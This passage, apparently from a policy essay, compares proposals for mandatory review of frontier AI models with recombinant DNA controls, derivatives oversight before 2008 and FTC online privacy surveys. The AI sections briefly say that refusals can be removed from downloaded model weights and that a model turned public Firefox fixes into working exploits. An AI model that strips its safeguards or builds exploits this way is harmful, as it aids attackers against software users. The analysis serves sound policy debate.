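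The government could also restrict access to the computers that run foreign models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and storing them at four bits each takes 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users would have to rent machines, so a law could forbid American cloud companies from hosting models that fail review. It could also require Hugging Face, a New York company through which Z.ai distributes its weights, to remove them. These restrictions would affect amateurs more than foreign intelligence services, which can use their own machines. They would also be easy to avoid with smaller models, since jyn estimates that GLM-5.3-flash runs on hardware costing between $5,000 and $15,000.

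Export controls on chips work earlier, by making it harder for a foreign developer to train a strong model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers American allegations that Moonshot used Nvidia chips subject to export controls and trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a form of copying called *distillation*. If the first allegation is true, some restricted chips got past the controls. The second would give withholding a model another use, because a rival can copy a model's answers only if it can query the model. Restricting access might therefore lengthen the lag as well as protect the public from misuse.

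Finally, a country can control sales in its own market. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and the compulsory tests that Demis Hassabis proposes for the United States could cover foreign models. Z.ai has been gaining Western customers, so it would have a commercial reason to submit to such tests. A bank, for example, would not want to use a model that had failed them. But a failed test would not deter the criminals whom the restriction of Mythos was meant to stop.

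### China's own rules

Castro expects foreign competitors to "face fewer constraints" than American companies would under a mandate, but that is doubtful for Chinese companies, at least at home. Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. The next year it required every generative AI service open to the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and conformed with "core socialist values", and registration became something like a licence.

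Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses this story to warn against review in the United States. But China has had a form of mandatory review for three years, and its developers have remained only months behind American ones. The story therefore also weakens the claim that American companies would have to wait for permission while Chinese rivals release whatever they like.

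That review did not prevent people in other countries from getting GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, and much of their focus is on the answers Chinese users receive. When jyn asked Z.ai's hosted version for pipe bomb instructions, it refused, as the law requires, but anyone could download the same model and remove the refusals. A government that strictly reviews services before release, but not weights, can therefore still allow the release of the models that most worry other countries. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese developers have begun to take the risk to other countries seriously, but the company made that decision itself.

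### What the delay buys

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Based on the dates above, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos gave its partners five to seven months to find and fix flaws.

Finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the fix, and the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes to the code before shipping them to users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from a user who merely opened a malicious web page. As AI finds flaws faster, attackers have more fixes to study, so a head start is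 worth much less to a company that takes weeks to deliver updates.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered much. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of harm and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. After a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called Black October, he largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page.

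By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had been repairing software with Mythos for nearly five months. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of those repairs were made, so the lack of a disaster in September does not show what would have happened then. Mythos may have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or the delay may have worked.

Another such period began in September, when OpenAI started selling GPT-6 Astra. Faisal reports that Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in every run it completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed every time. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model with that ability will appear between January and April 2027.

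## Recombinant DNA research

Biologists once paused some of their research together, which AI developers have never done. For seven months in 1974 and 1975, laboratories around the world postponed certain genetic engineering experiments because a committee of American scientists had asked them to. The pause is one of the best-known examples of scientific self-regulation because no law required it and no accident had occurred.

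Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. The bacteria are most often *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Scientists feared that the bacteria might acquire genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer and spread them outside the laboratory.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971, after a colleague objected, Stanford biochemist Paul Berg voluntarily gave up a planned experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. His example did not stop others. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" when scientists soon began requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, for the same type of experiment.

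In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. So from the beginning, they meant the pause to lead to rules from a government agency.

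The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and had much to gain from using it. Stanford applied for a patent on that method in November 1974, during the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Ordinary laboratory hygiene was enough for the least risky work. The most dangerous work needed airlocks, showers and filtered air, along with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to defer some experiments, such as copying toxin genes. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected to revise these standards, and noted in the conference's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that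 many hazards might prove less serious than they suspected.

As soon as the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research, which ended the purely voluntary phase. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, found no breach during those seven months, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a secret breach is possible. The pause was also fairly easy to accept, because it covered only two types of experiment and the scientists expected to review it within a year. Cook-Deegan compares it to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps, which is much easier than accepting a permanent limit on their engines.

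### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge ordinance

In June 1976 NIH replaced the interim rules with its own guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The NIH guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

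The guidelines were mandatory only for research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then required the scientists they funded to follow the guidelines too. Companies using their own money did not have to comply, but most chose to, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress.

Some local politicians did not think this was enough. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition. The city council suspended the riskier experiments in July 1976 and asked a committee of residents to study the matter. In February 1977 the council let the work proceed under an ordinance that added some safeguards and made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city, no matter who paid for the research. Several states and other local governments passed rules of their own, but none of the proposed federal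 controls became law. The National Library of Medicine writes that none of the proposed legal controls did, which is wrong about the state and local ones.

### Why Congress did not pass a law

By March 1977 most people involved expected a federal law and argued only about its contents. Some bills would have halted all the research until someone had assessed the risks, while others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. The two main bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee in 1977 and 1978 but never reached the floor. A milder Senate bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and others outside the NIH guidelines to notify the government of their work, also failed.

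Cook-Deegan gives several reasons for the loss of momentum. The NIH committee was working and had added nonscientists. Biologists increasingly thought the danger was low, partly because they had learned that different species exchange genes in nature. The first successes drew attention to the benefits, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Congress also did not know in the spring of 1977 that a leading laboratory had just broken the guidelines. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a stricter law, though it might also have reassured people that scientists corrected their mistakes.

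### The breaches and how they came to light

The laboratory was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which was racing Harvard and others to copy the gene for insulin. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a UCSF researcher, heard of the approval by telephone and apparently did not know he also had to wait for certification. He used the plasmid to copy the rat insulin gene.

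His laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept growing and examining the bacteria into early March. William Rutter, who headed the department, then told an NIH deputy director informally. By Rutter's account, the two decided not to disclose it formally. The researchers destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. When they announced their success in May, they did not mention the breach.

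The NIH office that oversaw the guidelines found out in September, when a reporter for *Science* called to ask about it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast under the rules. A Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter and Boyer in November. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, also had an uncomfortable hearing, and afterwards wrote in his diary that "it's vain to place all hope in the behavior of scientists" (*Excerpt from Fredrickson's diary on a hearing with Adlai Stevenson III* (1977)).

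More came out when the university later sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. In 1995 a federal district court found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, and that their published data came from the uncertified plasmid. It also found that commercial interests had driven their continued use of the results, although Rutter had told the Senate that such interests played no part. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, had contacted Lilly and Genentech, Boyer's company, within days of confirming the problem. His notes of one call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved."

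In 1997, an appeals court partly reversed the decision. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, ruled that breaking NIH's guidelines did not justify making the patents unenforceable, but his opinion stated that pBR322 "appears to have been used". The breach created no real danger, since tests soon showed that the plasmid was among the safest available, and NIH certified it in July 1977.

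The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no signed safety agreement for Charles Thomas's experiments at Harvard Medical School. Investigators found bureaucratic confusion but no unsafe work.

The third case was much more serious. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He had told the patients and his collaborators in Israel that he would not use recombinant DNA. Rumours reached NIH, and the Los Angeles Times published the story that October.

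These cases came to light through reporters, rumours and a campaign group, not through NIH's formal reporting system. The good record of compliance with the guidelines therefore depends partly on what outsiders happened to find.

### Commercial pressure or better evidence?

NIH began to relax the guidelines in December 1978 and had removed most of the restrictions by 1982. Scientists may have lost interest in restraint as the technology became valuable, or they may have learned that the work was safer than they had feared. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because the technology became valuable while scientists were learning more about its risks.

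| Year | NIH rules | Commercial milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | First guidelines, stricter than Asilomar's | Boyer co-founds Genentech |
| 1978 | First general relaxation, in December | Genentech announces human insulin made by bacteria |
| 1980 | Lower containment levels, in January and November | The Supreme Court allows patents on engineered organisms; Genentech sells shares to the public |
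| 1981 | Exemption for most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* | |
| 1982 | Further relaxation, but the rules still bind institutions with NIH funding | Bacterial insulin becomes the first approved drug made with recombinant DNA |

The events at UCSF are the best evidence for the commercial explanation. Private interests also tried to shape the rules. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), a patent administrator hoped that a science-oriented agency would oversee the field and treat the "proprietary aspects" of his programmes properly, and offered to help with lobbying. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, joined Allan Campbell in proposing to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties.

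The evidence that the risk was low is stronger. Infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested a hazard much like the one that had worried Berg's colleagues. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. Decades of later work have not produced the feared epidemics.

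The NIH committee also did not act as if it were simply giving way to industry. It rejected a proposal for a voluntary code and voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that remained binding on institutions with NIH funding. After the Cline affair, it began reviewing gene therapy, where the risk to patients was real. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time.

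Better evidence therefore explains most of the change in the rules, while commercial pressure helps to explain why one laboratory broke them. But because the danger turned out to be small, nobody learned whether biologists would have continued to hold back if the polyoma mice had fallen ill while insulin was extremely valuable. AI labs are closer to that situation, because in 2026 their models became more valuable and the evidence that the models could do harm became stronger.

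Restraint also slowed research. Fredrickson complained that the early rules had hampered the experiments needed to measure the risk. Walters estimates that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most, and considers that delay reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975.

### Grants and the threat of a law

Walters attributes much of the compliance to money. Most of the funding for this research in the 1970s came from the federal government, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose the means to work. NIH ended several of Cline's grants. It also suspended Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation, although he was eventually cleared. Thomas had publicly called the dangers imaginary, yet the members of his laboratory who spoke to investigators agreed that he had followed the rules.

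The funding condition did not cover work that a company paid for. Fredrickson's diary records such a case at UCSF, where Boyer's laboratory had made bacteria produce the hormone somatostatin. Rutter told Fredrickson that the laboratory had sent NIH no safety agreement because Genentech had paid for the work under a contract.

Even so, Genentech and Eli Lilly later voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee. The threat of a law may have encouraged companies to cooperate, as it seems to have done in other industries. Fredrickson used that threat with scientists. In Cook-Deegan's summary, he thought those who disliked the NIH committee should try what Congress had in mind. But companies were still submitting plans in 1980 and 1981, after the main bills had died, so the threat cannot be the whole explanation. By then the rules had also become easier to follow,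 and drug companies would need the government's approval to sell their products anyway.

### How far the case supports voluntary restraint

The pause shows that researchers can recognise a possible danger and agree to stop without a law, even when some of them have money at stake. It is much weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough, because the main funder's rules replaced the pause seven months later.

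Products also had to pass mandatory review. Eli Lilly could not sell insulin made by engineered bacteria in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1982. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of engineered products among the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency. The framework relied mainly on existing statutes, which opponents of a new AI law can cite as a precedent. But those statutes already required approval before a company could sell a new drug or pesticide, and no comparable federal statute covers frontier models.

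People who took part in these events doubt that the approach would work as well today. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most scientists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. Walters asked in 2000 whether bodies like the NIH committee still had a role once private investment in biomedical research clearly exceeded public funding. Neither was writing about AI, but both concerns apply to it. Anthropic and OpenAI get their money from investors and customers, so no agency can discipline them by withholding research grants. The government could use its purchases as leverage instead, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

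## Derivatives and investment banks

The biologists' voluntary pause led to binding rules from their main funder within two years, but American financial regulators took nearly the opposite course in the 1990s. They considered rules for the new and fast-growing derivatives market, saw little sign of trouble among its main firms, and advised Congress to leave most of it alone. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the FINRA system that Demis Hassabis wants to copy for AI, let the largest investment banks choose whether to accept supervision of their whole business. By the end of September 2008, one of the five banks that accepted was bankrupt and two had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks. The government had also rescued an insurer that had lost heavily in the unregulated derivatives market.

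That market was in *over-the-counter derivatives*. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. It is over-the-counter if two parties negotiate it privately instead of trading it on an exchange. Suppose a company pays a variable rate on a $10 million loan and fears that rates will rise. It can agree with a bank to pay a fixed 5% a year on $10 million and receive the variable rate in return. If the variable rate is 7% that year, the bank pays the company the 2% difference, or $200,000. This contract is an interest rate *swap*. The $10 million is its *notional amount* and never changes hands, so the enormous notional totals quoted for this market exaggerate the money at risk.

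### The dealers' framework of 1995

Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994 after losing roughly $1.7 billion on investments made largely with borrowed money. Two months later, a single trader's losses on futures and options brought down Barings, a 200-year-old British bank. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had already recommended federal regulation of every major derivatives dealer. Federal supervisors oversaw banks that dealt in derivatives but largely did not oversee dealers owned by securities firms and insurance companies.

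In March 1995, six investment banks known as the Derivatives Policy Group promised to follow common internal controls and to report each quarter to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the banks clearly hoped to forestall a law. The reports would cover each firm's 20 largest exposures, with code numbers in place of customers' names, and the firm's own estimates of how much it could lose. An outside auditor would check compliance. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had resisted asking Congress for a law, partly because he "would not know precisely what to ask for".

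John Dingell and Edward Markey, senior Democrats on the House Committee on Commerce (1995), praised the reporting but asked how anyone would enforce the framework. They also objected to its weak wording. A dealer that performed certain calculations for a customer, for example, "should make a good faith effort to perform those calculations accurately".

The firms kept their word on reporting. According to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996), five of the six had sent every report they had agreed to send, and the sixth ran its derivatives business under Bank of England oversight. But the framework did not provide for a firm breaking it or leaving. Neither agency could routinely inspect the dealers, set their capital requirements or order them to change anything. The audits were also limited. With no agreed criteria for a sound risk model, the auditors summarised their reviews of the firms'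 models without giving an opinion. Auditors hired under the White House accord on AI may face the same difficulty, because each company writes its own standards.

The framework left out insurers. GAO counted three insurance companies with derivatives dealers. These dealers' business had grown faster than that of the banks or securities firms in four of the five years GAO studied. State insurance regulators had no authority over the dealers, which GAO called "virtually unregulated". American International Group (AIG) owned such a dealer.

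### Brooksley Born's call for comment

Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, reopened the question in May 1998. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) asked 75 questions but proposed no rules. The questions included whether dealers should register, hold minimum capital or tell customers more about risks, and whether self-regulation could make government rules unnecessary. The CFTC had exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993, but argued in the paper that the market had since changed. The notional amount of the main contracts had grown by 154% in two and a half years, to $28.7 trillion, and GAO had found complaints about dealers' sales practices in cases where customers had lost an estimated $3.2 billion.

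The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected at once. The most serious objection was that swaps might count as futures, which generally had to trade on an exchange. A party that had lost money on a swap might then claim that the contract was illegal and refuse to pay. The CFTC had tried to prevent this by stating that all existing exemptions remained in force, but some dealers still feared for their contracts. The Securities Industry Association (SIA, 1998) argued that the CFTC lacked jurisdiction and that Congress had reserved the decision for itself. Other opponents warned that regulation could drive the business overseas (American Banker, *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*). Opponents of mandatory AI review make a similar argument today.

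In July Born warned the House that a bill to restrain her agency would stop it from acting in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to put about $3.6 billion into it. Even so, Congress limited the CFTC's power to make new rules on swaps until March 1999, and asked a group of senior regulators for advice.

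### The decision to leave the market alone

The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, acting as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, replied in November 1999, after Born had left office. Their report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), found "no compelling evidence of problems" with privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulating them under the futures law. They reasoned that customers were sophisticated and that most dealers belonged to groups that already had some federal oversight.

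For the rest, including insurers' dealers, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets relied on *counterparty discipline*, the idea that a firm's trading partners will refuse to deal with it, or demand better terms, if it takes too much risk. The group recommended no law for these dealers because their market share was small and this discipline seemed to be working. But it wanted regulators to oversee any clearing houses that developed for swaps, and it accepted that other rules might become necessary. It also asked for more information about the risks that securities firms' affiliates were taking. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, declined to endorse that request.

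Congress broadly followed this advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The Act removed most swaps between large or sophisticated parties from the CFTC's control and left the SEC little power over them except to pursue fraud.

The record of the 1990s was weak evidence for such a broad exemption. In a growing economy a careless dealer can go for years without a large loss, so a low number of failures is nearly as likely if dealers are careless as if they are careful. The record also came mostly from interest rate and currency contracts, which made up 98% of the market in 1998. AIG's losses on derivatives in 2008 came mainly from *credit default swaps*, in which the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a debt. These swaps were still rare when Born asked her questions, but by the end of 2007 their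 notional amount had reached about $58 trillion.

### AIG's rescue

At the end of 2007 AIG's dealer had credit default swaps outstanding on more than $500 billion of debt, including about $78 billion of complex securities backed largely by mortgages. It collected regular fees for this protection and, because AIG had an excellent credit rating, usually did not have to hand over collateral at the start. Many contracts required collateral later if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG, and in 2008 both happened. On 16 September, a day after a round of downgrades, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the company up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of its shares. AIG lost $99 billion that year, and the government's commitments to it peaked at about $182 billion. The government later recovered its money and made a profit.

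AIG's trading partners did impose discipline on it, but too late to protect the public. For years they accepted its promises because of its credit rating. When they became worried, each demanded collateral to protect itself, and together these demands drained the company of cash.

Born's inquiry might not have prevented this. Her agency had suggested in its paper that capital requirements for dealers could prove unnecessary, though such requirements might have limited what AIG sold. AIG also lost billions in a separate business, in which its state-regulated insurers lent out securities and invested the proceeds in mortgages. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was responsible for supervising the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank, but it did not stop the dealer.

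### The SEC's voluntary programme

The SEC could regulate an investment bank's brokerage, but not the parent company or many of its other businesses. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which let a bank volunteer to have its whole group supervised. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. All but Bear Stearns had also signed up to the 1995 framework.

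*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a review by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, lists the terms. Each bank agreed to maintain a documented system for controlling risk and to keep capital equal to at least 10% of its assets, adjusted for their risk. It had to hold enough cash and other resources to survive a year without new unsecured loans. It also agreed to report regularly to the SEC and let inspectors examine its books.

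In return, the banks' brokerages could calculate the capital they needed with mathematical models, which treated them more favourably than the standard rule did. The programme was voluntary under American law, but joining gave a bank a supervisor for its whole group. Without one, an American bank would probably have faced significant restrictions under a European directive.

Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in the week of 10 March 2008, and JPMorgan agreed to buy it that weekend with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that Bear Stearns collapsed even though it had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, which raised doubts about whether the requirements were adequate.

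SEC staff had seen many of the warning signs. They knew that the bank had borrowed heavily and that its growing holdings of mortgage securities exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were understaffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked so closely with traders that their independence was in doubt. The SEC staff did not make the bank reduce these risks. The watchdog found no record of them discussing with the bank what would happen if the mortgage market froze and the mortgages also went bad.

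The programme was small for its task. About 13 people worked in the office that monitored the banks, and seven carried out inspections. The SEC admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. It also let the banks' own internal auditors do critical work that the programme's rule assigned to outside auditors. The watchdog did not claim that any of these failings caused the collapse.

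### Cox's and Greenspan's conclusions

By late September the programme had almost no banks left to supervise. Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, announced the programme's end on 26 September. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) said the previous six months had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme, and he attributed the inspector general's main findings to the lack of a law giving any agency authority over these companies.

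Cox had an interest in blaming the law, since the alternative was to blame his own agency. *Shrinking capital ratios and growing* (2008) notes that the SEC could not force Bear Stearns to raise capital, but it also reports that SEC staff only asked whether the bank was considering it and applied no pressure, even informally. So nobody learned how the bank would have responded to a firm request. In a written reply to the watchdog, SEC staff drew a broader lesson than Cox and questioned the supervision of "all types of financial institutions, not just investment banks".

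Greenspan, who had retired from the Federal Reserve in 2006, testified to a House committee on 23 October. The Los Angeles Times' *What the oracle didn't see* quotes his admission that he had "made a mistake" in presuming that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders. But he thought he had been only "partially" wrong to resist regulating some securities, according to Reuters' *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan says he's "shocked"*.

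His admission is a problem for Daniel Lyons's argument that reputation and commercial interest will lead AI companies to police themselves. Bear Stearns and Lehman had strong commercial reasons to avoid ruin but still misjudged their risks.

### Did the 2004 rule cause the rise in leverage?

*Leverage* is the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. At a ratio of 33 to 1, roughly that of Bear Stearns shortly before it collapsed, a 3% fall in asset values wipes out the capital. After the crisis, many critics claimed that the SEC's 2004 rule had abolished a limit of 12 or 15 to 1 and so allowed the investment banks' leverage to rise above 30 to 1.

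Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge of the programme, rejected this account, as the economist Andrew Lo later did. The old limit applied only to a bank's brokerage, but the critics were quoting the leverage of the whole group. A brokerage could also choose a different test, based on what its customers owed it, which had no 15-to-1 limit. And several of the banks were more leveraged in 1998, before the rule, than in 2006. The rule alone therefore does not seem to explain the rise. The SEC can still be criticised more narrowly, for agreeing to supervise entire groups without setting any limit on their leverage.

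Compulsory supervision did not prevent failures or rescues at other lenders. On 25 September 2008, the date of the watchdog's report, regulators closed Washington Mutual in the largest bank failure in American history. Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve supervised, needed $45 billion of government capital. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that a mandate would have saved Bear Stearns. It is stronger evidence that a firm can meet every agreed requirement and still be in danger if the requirements measure the wrong things, which can also happen under a mandate.

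### The Dodd-Frank Act and the parallel with AI

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which replaced much of this voluntary oversight with legal duties. Swap dealers must register, hold capital and report their trades. Many standard swaps must go through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both. For many other swaps, dealers must exchange collateral directly, which makes it harder for a firm to build up promises like AIG's with little collateral to back them. The Act also created a council that can place large financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision even if they are not banks. Under the Act, the SEC repealed a related scheme that let investment banks opt in to supervision. No firm was using it, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Final Rule*.

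The 1999 advice is the closest parallel to the argument about AI. Derivatives dealers had gone several mostly calm years without a disaster that spread to the wider economy, and the leading securities firms had kept their voluntary promises. Officials treated the lack of serious problems as a reason to exempt most of the market by law, including dealers that had promised nothing and contracts that had hardly been tried. People who reject mandatory review because Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026 are likewise using a short record to judge other developers and future models.

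The AI labs' record is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the dealers' was. The dealers mainly filed reports and avoided large failures, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI delayed or gave up products after finding a danger. Declining to pass an AI mandate would also be a smaller step than Congress took in 2000, since Congress could still act after the next warning. The 2000 Act took authority away from the regulators, so when the market in credit default swaps grew rapidly, neither the CFTC nor the SEC could impose capital or collateral rules without a new law.

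## Online privacy

In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also ran the tests of video game sales, advised Congress not to impose a legal duty on websites because companies were improving their privacy practices without one. Some commentators reasoned much the same way about AI labs in 2026. The FTC's case is the closest historical test of that reasoning, because the agency stated it openly and then measured again within a year.

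The FTC judged websites by four principles, which governments had developed since the 1970s. *Notice* means telling people what data a site collects and how it uses that data. *Choice* means letting people refuse any use of their data other than the one they gave it for. *Access* means letting people see and correct their data, and *security* means protecting the data from theft or misuse.

### Three surveys in three years

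FTC staff examined 1,402 commercial websites in March 1998. Of the 674 in the main sample, 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online*, published that June. Even a link for joining a mailing list counted as a disclosure. Of the 111 most popular sites, 71% disclosed something. Their owners, unlike those of sites in the main sample, had known that the FTC would check them.

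The FTC asked Congress to protect children's data by law, and Congress did so within four months. For adults, the FTC preferred to give industry more time. But in July 1998 it showed Congress a model law to consider if self-regulation failed, so the improvement that followed happened under an explicit threat of regulation.

Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, carried out the next surveys with industry funding. In the FTC's report to Congress, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999) wrote that 66% of the 361 busy sites in Culnan's sample disclosed something, but only 10% addressed all four principles. The report, which the commissioners approved by three votes to one, concluded that a law was "not appropriate at this time". Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that most of the commissioners recommended no legislation "because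 of this progress", as American Banker's *FTC Chairman No Need for Web Privacy Legislation* reported. He predicted that privacy policies would be nearly universal in 2000.

The rise from 14% to 66% probably overstated the pace of progress. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a business directory that did not rank sites by traffic, while Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest servers. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned that this prevented a direct comparison. Among the most popular sites, where the samples were more alike, the share rose from 71% to 93%. Sheila Anthony, the commissioner who disagreed with the advice, gave more weight to the low scores on all four principles. She called notice an essential first step but said it was not enough if the practices behind it were "toothless".

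In February and March 2000 the FTC repeated its own survey, using a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. This time staff also analysed what the disclosures promised. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that nearly all the sites now disclosed something, but only a minority met all four principles even in part.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
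|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample: any disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Main sample: privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| Main sample: all four principles | Not measured | 10% | 20% |
| Most popular sites: any disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Most popular sites: privacy policy | 44% | 81% | 97% |
| Most popular sites: all four principles | Not measured | 22% | 42% |

The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress to require all four principles by law. The majority had concluded that industry's own efforts could not ensure that the rest of the market would follow the industry's leaders. Thomas Leary voted against the request but still wanted a law, one that would require only clear notices and would also cover offline businesses. He doubted in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that the growing number of disclosures had left consumers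 any better informed.

Orson Swindle opposed any law in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*. He pointed out that the 2000 survey had used a stricter test of the four principles than Culnan had. On the most comparable test, the share of sites passing had risen in one year from 10% to 25% in the main sample and from 22% to 57% among the most popular sites. He also objected that the majority had set a standard industry could not meet, because no system of self-regulation had ever brought in every company, and that it had not weighed the costs of a law. Some small websites had already stopped serving children because of the new children's privacy rules. One lawyer expected those rules to cost each of her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year.

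Swindle's figures weaken the case that self-regulation had failed, because they show that the protections themselves were improving too. But three-quarters of the main sample still fell short after two years of pressure from the FTC. The 1999 advice was based on a trend among willing companies, and the 2000 survey could not show whether the rest would ever follow.

### Why privacy policies were a poor measure

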